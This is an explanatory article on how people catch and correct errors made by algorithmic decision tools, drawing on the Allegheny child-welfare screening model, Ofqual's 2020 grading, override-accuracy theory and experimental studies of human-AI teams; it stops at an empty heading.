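# Human correction of errors in algorithmic decision-making

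## What can go wrong in an automated decision, and where people can correct it

Courts, welfare offices, hospitals, schools and firms use software to score or decide individual cases, for example which defendant to release before trial, who qualifies for a benefit, or what grade a pupil gets. The software makes mistakes, and organisations commonly rely on people to catch them. Research on human correction of algorithmic errors examines when people catch them.

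When a teacher or neighbour calls the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be suffering neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family ("screen in") or close the call ("screen out"). Since August 2016, a predictive risk model, which the county describes on its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, has helped the worker decide. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains how the model worked in its first year and a half. It used county records about everyone connected with the call, including earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. For each child, it estimated the chance of a later removal from home and the chance of another call to the hotline. The worker saw one whole number from 1 to 20, the highest result for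 any child on either estimate. If the removal score reached 18 for any child, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", though the worker could still close it if a supervisor agreed.

The model is a decision tool, which is software that scores individual cases, recommends what to do about them, or decides them. Some decision tools are simple risk formulas and others are large language models. The call worker is the reviewer, the person who sees the tool's output for a case and can accept or change it. When she closes a call that the software has labelled mandatory, her decision is an override because it departs from the tool's recommendation. With middling scores, it is less clear what counts as an override, since a score such as 9 out of 20 doesn't correspond to a particular recommendation.

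### Four kinds of error

A wrong input is false or missing data about a case, and it can lead a tool to give a bad answer even when the tool works exactly as its makers intended. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that in Allegheny, a fault made some live database queries wrongly return zeros, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model would have produced from the true record. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly so. Before the score appears, county staff validate the caller's information against official data, add relevant members of the household and cross-check names, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department. These checks can catch a misidentified parent, but not a faulty query later in the process.

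In other cases, the data are true but the tool's inputs don't include the decisive fact, which is a missed circumstance. The Allegheny score is computed from administrative records, so it leaves out what the caller has just described. Old records cause the same problem. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker for whom a prison term ten years back "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The record of the sentence may be accurate, but it leaves out the ten years since. For *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers defended their departures from the score on similar grounds, saying that it relied too heavily on history and on particular risk factors, and that it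 lacked context. These are the reasons the workers gave in meetings, and they do not prove that the missing facts mattered.

A systematic error recurs across a group of cases and shows only when somebody compares many of them. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades based on each school's past results. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that students from disadvantaged backgrounds were disproportionately affected. A pupil who got a B where her teacher had predicted an A could not tell from her own result whether the algorithm had marked her down because of her school's past results or her teacher had predicted too high a grade.

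The last kind, a wrong objective, is a flaw in what the tool's makers built it to predict, or in the decision to use it at all. Child protection agencies want to know which children are in danger, but no database records this, so developers need a stand-in. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a related tool in another county, describes the usual choice, which is to predict whether child protective services will remove the child from home within two years, on the reasoning that removal implies a high risk of maltreatment. Removal often does imply high risk, but it is officials who decide on it, and a child can suffer harm without being removed. A model that predicted removals perfectly would reproduce the agency's own habits, good and bad. In the Ofqual case, one could object to using the tool at all, on the grounds that a pupil's grade should not depend on how earlier pupils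 at her school performed, however accurate the resulting statistics.

A reviewer with one file open can find a wrong input or a missed circumstance if she has something to check the output against, such as the original records, the caller's account or the person concerned. She cannot see a systematic error from one file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats fairness between groups as something overseers monitor over days or weeks with aggregate data. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) also distinguishes inaccurate outputs from unfair ones as things an overseer has to detect. To find a wrong objective, people have to ask what the tool is for, because even many comparisons may not reveal a tool that pursues the wrong goal consistently for everyone.

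However, workers' case-by-case decisions can reduce a systematic error that no individual worker has noticed. GroupLens reports that Allegheny workers reduced the tool's racial disparities "whether they acted intentionally or not". Workers can also notice an error without fixing its source. A worker could set aside an odd score after reading one family's file, and the faulty query would still return zeros for the next family. The tool showed workers only the score, not the values behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have spotted the fault if they had seen those values, but might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the files.

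### Before use, at the decision, and afterwards

People can examine a tool before an organisation relies on it. One way is stakeholder deliberation, a structured discussion in which decision-makers, affected people or both give reasons and recommend changes. This is the natural time to challenge a wrong objective, because nobody has yet built routines around the tool. Participants can also ask which groups the training data serve badly. Some systematic errors will stay hidden until real cases accumulate, so people often have to examine the tool again after launch, using records of those cases. One example is what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people monitor performance over many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. The people who examine a tool may not have the power to change it. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could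 not alter how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review but was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements.

The second opportunity for correction comes at the decision itself, when a reviewer can override the tool's output. The EDPS considers this stage potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. The reviewer may also know things that the tool does not. But she has only one case in front of her and little time, and formal authority to override may not be enough, because reviewers may fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later proves correct, or feel unqualified to dispute a tool that handles specialised data.

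After the decision, the affected person can appeal or complain. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog (2025), two EU laws on online platforms rely on this arrangement, allowing software to take down a post by itself and involving qualified staff only when the user objects. The essay expresses doubt that the mere presence of a person corrects much. Still, an appellant has first-hand knowledge of the circumstances, which a reviewer often lacks, and a strong motive to point out a false record. But she must know there is something to contest. In Allegheny, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, so they can never be sure what part the algorithm played. Harm may also have occurred by the time anyone hears the case. Legal duties to provide human review exist in several fields, and they differ in which of these moments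 they cover.

### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers use spatial metaphors to describe a person's role in an automated decision. A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's input. A human is on the loop when the system makes decisions by default and the person can stop or change them. A human is over the loop when the person sets the system's objectives and reviews its aggregate performance.

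The first two definitions follow *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which criticises the use of "in the loop" for everything from labelling training data to a manager's theoretical power to override a hiring recommendation. Under the paper's causal test, a person is in the loop if there would be no output unless they acted, and on the loop if there would be an output anyway but they can intervene. Someone who must sign off on a decision is therefore in the loop, even if they sign as a matter of routine, while someone who only has 30 seconds to veto it is on the loop. The Allegheny call worker is in the loop because no call is screened without her.

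One person can oversee a system in several ways at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver must confirm each lane change, may override the car's choice of route, and has no time to intervene when the car brakes in an emergency, though somebody could adjust the braking thresholds in advance. Baum and Laux also classify setting such limits in advance, and periodic review afterward, as "on the loop". The term "over the loop" comes from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which also describes how each arrangement typically fails. People in the loop rubber-stamp decisions when cases come quickly, people on the loop become less vigilant over time, and people over the loop notice harm to individuals late.

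We cannot tell from these labels whether the person corrects anything. Baum and Laux themselves insist that effective oversight requires information, ability and authority as well as a causal position.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias means following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to notice or act on a problem because the tool did not flag it. Their example is a pilot who relies on cockpit alerts instead of looking for trouble himself. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a mistaken recommendation and disregards information that contradicts it, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary invasive test. At the hotline, an omission error would be closing a call about a child in danger because the score is low. A commission error would be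 investigating a family because the score is high, although the file and the call both suggest that nothing is wrong.

To establish automation bias, someone has to show that a tool's recommendation was wrong and that the person following it had the means to know that. The EDPS gives as a classic case the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending and who frequently followed it in practice. This does not by itself show bias, because officers would also have followed the tool frequently if it were usually right. Another EDPS example comes closer. In a 2023 experiment, radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI system gave them incorrect suggestions, and experienced radiologists were affected too.

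Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a tool's output even though following it would give better results. Researchers first described it as a reaction to seeing an algorithm err. In studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people who repeatedly saw a tool make the same mistake came to rely on it less, and some people knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the output. The caseworkers whom Eiermann and colleagues studied paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, which counts as aversion only if the middle scores would have improved their decisions.

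Automation bias, or accepting too much of an algorithm's output, and algorithm aversion, or accepting too little, call for opposite remedies. Social accountability reduces automation bias, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, while giving people some control over the algorithm makes them more willing to use it. A manager who misjudges which failing her staff have can make it worse by choosing the wrong remedy. If they already distrust the tool, a warning about its errors will lead them to discard more of its correct outputs, and if they already defer to it, a campaign to build trust will let more of its mistakes through. Requiring a supervisor's approval for every override discourages justified overrides as well as unfounded ones. A better way to tell wrong outputs from right ones, which Gaube and colleagues call appropriate reliance, would help with either failing,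 but it is harder to provide than caution or confidence.

De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the type of task, together with the level of automation, as a sign of whether automation bias or algorithm aversion will dominate. They observe that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit or a disease in a patient, where a person could in principle establish the truth. Research on aversion has mostly concerned forecasts, such as sales, students' marks or whether a defendant will reoffend. They may be right, but the pattern partly reflects which tasks researchers chose to study, and comparing separate literatures provides weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the task.

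### The missing answer key

Measuring how well reviewers catch errors requires knowing which outputs were errors. A diagnosis can usually be checked against the facts, but a forecast is harder to judge. If a family has a score of 19 and the children come to no harm, the score was not necessarily wrong, because a high risk does not make harm certain.

Many outcomes also go unobserved. Allegheny's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and the county cannot investigate them all. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case, which gives some indication of whether the hotline worker was right to screen the call in. Calls that the worker screened out get no such check, so it is much harder to tell from the records whether those decisions were right.

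Researchers have several ways round this difficulty, each with limits. Theorists assume error rates for the tool and the reviewer and calculate when overriding would raise accuracy, but the real rates remain unknown. Experimenters can use cases with known answers or plant errors deliberately, though their participants usually know that no child or defendant depends on the result. Records of deployed tools contain decisions that did matter, but researchers using them need a substitute for the correct answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that the database fault had distorted and compared workers' decisions with the corrected scores. This can show whether workers resisted a miscalculated score, though a correctly calculated score may still misjudge the family. Randomised trials inside organisations can isolate the effect of giving staff a tool, but only on the outcomes the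 organisation records.

The difficulty is greater when the objective is wrong, because people may disagree about what the right answer would be. Studies of deliberation and case reports from public bodies can record which objections participants raised, whether anyone changed their mind and whether the tool changed, but they rarely yield an error rate. Appeals produce rulings on individual cases, but only for people who learned of the decision, thought it was wrong and had the means to contest it.

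## When overriding can raise accuracy: the theory

Suppose that we could tell which of a tool's outputs are right. The tool answers yes or no, for example "investigate" or "close the call", and a share *a* of its answers is right. A reviewer looks at every case. She overrides a share *h* of the wrong outputs (her catch rate) and a share *f* of the right ones (her false-override rate). With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives a right decision, and overriding a right output always gives a wrong one. Accuracy after review is therefore

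*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

where *a*(1 − *f*) represents the right outputs she left alone and (1 − *a*)*h* the wrong outputs she corrected. Review helps only if this sum is greater than *a*. That requires (1 − *a*)*h* > *af*, or

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The left side of the inequality (1 − *a*)*h* > *af* is the share of cases in which an override corrects a mistake, and the right side is the share in which an override introduces one. So review raises accuracy exactly when more than half of overrides are right. This condition is easier to check than the inequality, because an organisation needs to examine only the cases reviewers overrode. To measure *h*, it would also have to find the mistakes reviewers let through.

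The condition is harder to meet when the tool is more accurate. A reviewer who catches half of the tool's mistakes and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers has an *h*/*f* of 10. She raises accuracy if the tool is 90% accurate, because the ratio must then exceed 9, but lowers it if the tool is 95% accurate, because the ratio must then exceed 19.

| Cases reviewed | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Net change |
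|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from a 90% accurate tool | 900 | 100 | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| 1,000 from a 95% accurate tool | 950 | 50 | 25 | 47.5 | −22.5 |
| 200 uncertain cases from the 90% tool | 120 | 80 | 40 | 6 | +34 |
| 800 confident cases from the 90% tool | 780 | 20 | 10 | 39 | −29 |

The lower half of the table splits the 90% accurate tool's cases by how confident the tool is. The tool makes so few mistakes in the 800 confident cases that the reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects. If she reviews only the 200 uncertain cases, she adds 34 correct decisions, compared with 5 if she reviews all 1,000, and does a fifth of the work. One can use the same reasoning to estimate the value of reviewing each individual case.

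All these figures assume that *h* and *f* stay the same regardless of which cases she reviews or which tool she uses, but they may change. Cases that are uncertain for the tool may also be hard for her. If her catch rate on them fell to 30% and her false-override rate rose to 20%, she would correct 24 mistakes and introduce 24, leaving no gain. A more accurate tool might also leave only subtle mistakes, which would lower *h*, or she might trust it more, which would lower both rates.

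### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting correct decisions treats every mistake as equally bad. If sending home a patient who is bleeding internally does nine times as much harm as admitting one who is well, a doctor should change "discharge" to "admit" whenever she thinks the patient has more than a 10% chance of needing treatment. To change "admit" to "discharge", she should be more than 90% sure that the patient doesn't need it. In general, an override is worthwhile if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, exceeds the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm it would cause. A cautious doctor's overrides can therefore do good on balance even if most of them are wrong.

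Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied emergency-room doctors' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals. They compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as pulse and haemoglobin. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time, judged by whether the patient later needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or came back after being sent home. A rule that admitted everyone scoring above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But the doctors admitted 99% of the patients who had one of these outcomes, compared with 73% under the rule.

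In every 1,000 patients, the rule would have avoided about 350 needless admissions and missed about 110 more patients who needed care. The doctors' decisions are preferable if missing one such patient is worse than three or four needless admissions. But the hospital could also lower the rule's threshold. Admitting everyone who scored above 2 would have caught 97% of the patients who did badly and been right 66% of the time. Evaluators should therefore check whether reviewers are correcting a tool's mistakes or only compensating for a badly chosen threshold.

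### The broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts his best-known example. An actuarial table, which predicts from past frequencies, gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday. But this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that will be right to ignore the table and put the chance near zero.

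The example belongs to a long debate between clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in her head, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that a delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of delinquents from similar homes do, since his future depends on his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later replied to similar objections in medicine that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too.

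The evidence has mostly favoured formulas. Recht describes a 1928 study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men up for parole in Illinois on 21 factors, one point each, and compared the totals with two prison psychiatrists' forecasts. Of the men Burgess's method marked as safe, 86% kept to their parole, compared with 85% and 80% of those the psychiatrists marked as safe. Of the men it marked as likely violators, 51% did violate, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. A 2000 review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons. Formulas were clearly better in 46% of them, experts in fewer than 6%, and the two performed about equally in the rest.

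These comparisons tested experts against formulas, whereas a reviewer sees the formula's answer and decides whether to change it. Meehl also framed the question so that both sides had the same data, which excludes broken-leg cases. His early evidence was narrow as well. In a passage quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that nearly all the studies predicted reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training.

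Recht argues that formulas win under Meehl's conditions almost by definition. If 70% of people with identical recorded facts will reoffend, anyone who has only those facts does best, on average, by predicting that all of them will, which is right 70% of the time. An expert who predicts otherwise for some of them, without further information, will be wrong more often. A formula fitted to enough past cases approaches this best rule if the future resembles the past.

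A reviewer who knows about a broken leg has extra information. Meehl accepted that experts might notice such exceptions, but he insisted that somebody count how often they were right. When people did count, the results were disappointing. In a 1989 article excerpted by CogSci Summaries, Meehl and his colleagues Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians left to their own judgement "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

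An invented example shows how overriding for weak reasons can lower accuracy. Suppose a colleague of Glotz's overrides the table on 50 of 1,000 Fridays. On ten of those 50, Glotz has a broken leg. On the other 40, the colleague only thought he looked tired, and he goes to the cinema on about 36 of them. She has made about 14 right overrides and 36 wrong ones, even though she spotted every broken leg.

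### Where good overrides come from

If the tool already makes the best use of its inputs, a reviewer can improve on it only with private information, meaning relevant facts that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, base their analysis of bail decisions on this distinction. They also warn that private information can add noise, and most judges in their study did worse than the algorithm when overriding it.

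Real tools often fall short of the best rule, so a reviewer may help even without extra facts if her mistakes fall on different cases from the tool's. If she learned her job from the same records that trained the tool, she may make the same mistakes. Access to the raw data also helps, because it lets her check the tool's inputs. A call worker in Allegheny who opened a family's file could see a history of referrals that the faulty query had turned into zeros.

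In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, Chen, Hu and Li (2022) work out when human knowledge is worth imposing on an algorithm. In their example, pricing software recommends that the manager of a petrol station charge $5.10 a gallon. She knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80, so she caps the price at $5.00. The final price is the lower of the software's price and her cap. If her cap is never below the best price, it can only help, but a very high cap will rarely take effect. A cap that is too low will sometimes lower a good price.

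Their first result is that the cap usually does no good once there is enough data, because the software's error shrinks towards zero while the manager's rule of thumb stays as rough as it was. They then identify three situations in which the cap can still help: when the software leaves out something important, such as competitors' prices; when it assumes the wrong relationship, for example that demand falls in a straight line as prices rise; and when its data contain errors. More data of the same kind won't fix these problems. The analysis assumes that there is one best decision and that losses never shrink as one moves further from it, which suits prices and forecasts better than a choice between two treatments. It also lets the person set only a cap, a floor or both, though these limits may vary from case to case, whereas a caseworker can replace a recommendation outright.

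### When a person and a tool can beat both

The override condition compares review with the tool working alone. Researchers often set a stricter standard, complementarity, which requires the person and the tool together to do better than either would alone. An agency that now relies on unaided staff might gain from a tool without achieving complementarity.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and assign the doctor and the algorithm an average error for each type. The combined decision is a weighted mixture of the doctor's and the algorithm's. In their example, there are two equally common types of patient, and the error is how many grades a forecast of disease severity is off by. On average, the doctor is off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5.

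| | Doctor's error (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's error (type 1, type 2) | Weight on the doctor (type 1, type 2) | Combined average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor trusted on the wrong type | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Doctor trusted on the right type | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Right type, and strengths differ more | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

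Only the combination in the bottom row beats the algorithm's 0.5. In the middle row the doctor leans towards her own judgement on the right patients, but her advantage there is too small to make up for the weight she still gives herself on the others. Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case, if both have constant error rates across types, or if the weight never varies. They also give an exact condition:

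(*D* − *A*) × average(*w*) < Cov(*w*, *u*)

Here *D* and *A* are the doctor's and the algorithm's average errors, and *w* is the weight on the doctor. For each type of case, *u* is how much worse than usual the algorithm does, minus how much worse than usual the doctor does. The covariance, Cov, is large when the doctor gets more weight on the cases where she has the advantage. It is 0.175 in the bottom row, above the required 0.125, but only 0.1 in the middle row.

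Complementarity can make decisions less fair. Donahue and colleagues show that a combination which achieves it cannot reduce the error for every type of case compared with the doctor alone. In the bottom row, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to ethnic groups, for example, the error falls for one group and rises for the other.

The proofs assume that, on each type of case, the combined error lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. This might not hold, because a doctor who sees the algorithm's answer might look again and notice something both had missed, or become confused and do worse than either. The example also assumes knowledge of where the doctor or the algorithm is stronger, which a real reviewer rarely has.

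Letting whoever is surer decide cannot reliably replace this knowledge, even if both parties' predictions are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 95% chance happen 95% of the time. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider every fixed rule for turning two such predictions into a yes or no. They prove that any rule that does not essentially always follow the same party will, in some settings, be less accurate than the *worse* of the two.

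For example, a reviewer might be 95% sure in each of 100 cases and right in 95 of them. The tool disagrees with her in only five, and those may be the five in which she is wrong. If so, her confidence is justified across the 100 cases, but she would be wrong every time she overrode the tool. The theorem makes one exception, for a party who is completely certain. A reviewer who overrides the tool only when she is completely certain does no harm, provided that her certainty is always justified. The broken leg is close to this case, while the colleague who thought that Glotz looked tired was relying on a hunch.

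The theorem leaves room for useful collaboration because it covers people who know only each other's stated probabilities, with no guarantee that their errors are independent. An organisation that keeps records of predictions, overrides and outcomes can learn in which kinds of disagreement the reviewer tends to be right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when the correlation between the two parties' errors exceeds a certain threshold, no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better party, because the two disagree mostly when both are guessing. The idea is plausible, but their formula for the threshold is exact only when both parties are barely better than a coin toss, and they only sketch the proofs.

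Guo and colleagues also exclude discussions that produce new answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team with more than two options may choose one that neither party first proposed. Having more than two options also means the simple override formula needs adjusting, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong grade may replace it with another wrong grade. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that most of the formal work concerns one person and one algorithm. Many real decisions also involve a supervisor or a panel.

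### Testing whether people know something the tool does not

A reviewer can be less accurate than a tool and still know something useful. Alur, Laine and their co-authors devised a test for this and applied it to the emergency-room records. They paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score and randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing relevant beyond those inputs, the swaps should improve the decisions about as often as they worsen them.

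In 1,000 such pairs, the swap would have made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the other pairs it would have made no difference, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. The doctors could evidently tell some identical-looking patients apart. They might, for instance, have asked about blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

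No algorithm using only those nine facts could therefore capture everything the doctors knew, though one that also had a list of the patient's medicines might capture more of it. The test does not show that doctors should make the final decision, since they may have good information and give it the wrong weight. The comparison also becomes unreliable if a decision changes the outcome, as when admission prevents a death. Alur and colleagues reduced a related problem by relying partly on treatment decisions that other specialists made after admission.

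Angelova and colleagues use a different comparison to separate skill from leniency. If a bail judge overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, the defendants she releases should have the same rate of misconduct as those released by an algorithm set to release equally many. She predicts better than the algorithm if their rate is lower and worse if it is higher. The researchers also train a second algorithm to imitate each judge using only the recorded facts. A judge who predicts better than this imitation is probably making good use of information outside the record, while one who predicts worse is probably adding noise.

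Identical pairs hardly exist in X-rays and other complex data. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead look for groups of cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully tell apart, and ask whether an expert can. They prove that if the expert's judgement varies with the truth inside such a group, a simple formula that uses this judgement will be more accurate than every algorithm in the class. Its average squared error will be lower by at least four times the square of the covariance between judgement and truth, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

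One test of this used 500 chest X-rays and eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. For 148 patients, about 30%, all eight algorithms reported a collapse. Three radiologists did better than the algorithms on this group, by a measure that gives no credit for diagnosing a collapse in every patient. The published percentages correspond to 106 patients with a collapse and 42 without. If allowed to override the algorithms, one radiologist would have corrected 18 false alarms but missed 17 real collapses, another would have corrected 8 and missed 7, and the third would have corrected 20 and missed 29. Accuracy on this group would therefore have barely risen with the first two and fallen with the third.

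The radiologists' opinions were still useful. When the radiologist with 18 corrections called a lung clear, it was clear about half the time, compared with about a fifth when she reported a collapse. A hospital could use that difference to decide who needs a second scan. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they might have done better if they had also seen the patient. On the other hand, they were scored against the majority opinion of five other radiologists, who may share their habits.

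### What accuracy leaves out

All of these calculations use a given definition of a right answer. If a child protection tool predicts removal from home, *h* and *f* measure how well a worker predicts removals. A worker who overrides the tool because she thinks the agency removes too many children will appear to be making mistakes. A higher catch rate would not show whether she or the agency is right.

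People may also want human judgement for reasons other than accuracy. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that how someone reaches a prediction may matter more than the prediction itself. Alur, Raghavan and Shah note that even where their method would favour automation, people can be essential for accountability. A family refused a benefit may want an official who can explain the refusal and answer for it, even if she introduces at least as many errors as she corrects.

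Recht warns that decision-support tools can also erode decision-makers' expertise, tire them and take over their discretion. A calculation that treats *h* as fixed does not account for these effects. Reviewers who rarely decide cases themselves may gradually lose the skill to catch the tool's mistakes.

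## Experiments that compare people, algorithms and the two together

A reviewer improves on a tool if more than half of her overrides are right, but how often real people manage that has to be measured. Researchers have participants decide a set of cases alone, run the tool on the same cases, and then have either the same participants or different ones decide the cases after seeing the tool's output. The researchers know the right answers, so they can score all three.

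The conclusions of these experiments depend on which scores researchers compare. Suppose that doctors read 70% of scans correctly, a tool reads 85%, and doctors who see the tool's output read 80%. The tool has improved the doctors' accuracy, which researchers call augmentation, but the tool alone would have read more scans correctly. Synergy, also called complementarity, requires doctors with the tool to outperform both doctors alone and the tool alone. Augmentation is still the more useful standard where law or ethics rules out letting the tool decide.

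### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of experiments of this kind published between January 2020 and June 2023. They searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported all three scores. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, since many experiments tested several versions of a tool or measured several outcomes.

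Some experiments measured errors in estimated house prices, and others the percentage of images that participants classified correctly. Vaccaro and her colleagues put these results on one scale using Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far participants' scores typically lie from the average), with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 percentage points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

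On average, the experiments found augmentation but no synergy. People with a tool did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people or the tool alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished. The researchers found no such sign of missing results in the second comparison.

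Neither figure measures whether review improves on the tool alone, which is the comparison behind the override condition. The preprint of the same study, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), estimates the average effect for that comparison at 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so it could be zero. The effect also differs greatly between groups of experiments. In the table, a positive number means that people with the tool did better.

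| Comparisons | Number | Against people alone | Against the tool alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| Tool better alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +1.07 | +0.19 |

When the tool was better alone, people who had the last word lost part of its advantage. When the person was better alone, the two together beat both. (Some figures that ought to be identical, such as 0.40 and 0.46, differ because they come from separate statistical models.)

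Participants in decision tasks chose between options or gave a number, as reviewers of decision tools usually do, while those in creation tasks produced something open-ended, such as a written summary. The gain in creation tasks is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks.

An agency has most reason to adopt a tool that outperforms its staff. In experiments where the tool outperformed people, it improved their decisions the most, but they were still less accurate with its help than the tool was alone. An agency that adopts such a tool and leaves the final decision to staff could expect similar results.

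### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and two co-authors, who compared different tasks using the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate tools.

| Task | Tool alone | People alone | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

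For every 100 hotel reviews, the tool got 27 wrong and the participants who saw its answers got 31 wrong, so their overrides must have introduced four more mistakes than they corrected. In the bird task, they got 10 wrong where the tool got 27 wrong, which means they must have corrected at least 17 of its mistakes.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the tool. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation for the hotel review results is that people who score 55% do little better than chance, so they have little to add even if they judge well when to trust the tool. The two explanations are hard to separate, because someone who can identify a bird can also tell when the tool has misidentified it.

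In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the tool's output. Only three experiments divided the work between person and tool in advance. In one, physiotherapists reviewed the analysis of each patient and gave the tool feedback on particular features before it made the assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the tool alone. In another, a tool classified the images for which it estimated that its confidence would be higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the tool alone. In the third, people edited summaries that a tool had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote alone. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work is generally better.

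### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Designers often try to help reviewers by showing why the tool gave its answer or how confident it is. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from either. The average effect of combining person and tool, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 when the tool's confidence was displayed and −0.29 when it was not.

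These averages may hide the effect of learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) went back to the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical experiment took one session, with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. The average was −0.31 when participants saw explanations without feedback, and +0.30 when they got both. An explanation may be of little use to someone who never finds out whether answers explained in that way tend to be correct.

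The evidence for this is thin. The +0.30 estimate comes from 24 comparisons and has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback. Many real reviewers would have trouble getting feedback anyway, as Allegheny's call workers do on the calls they screen out.

### Newer tools

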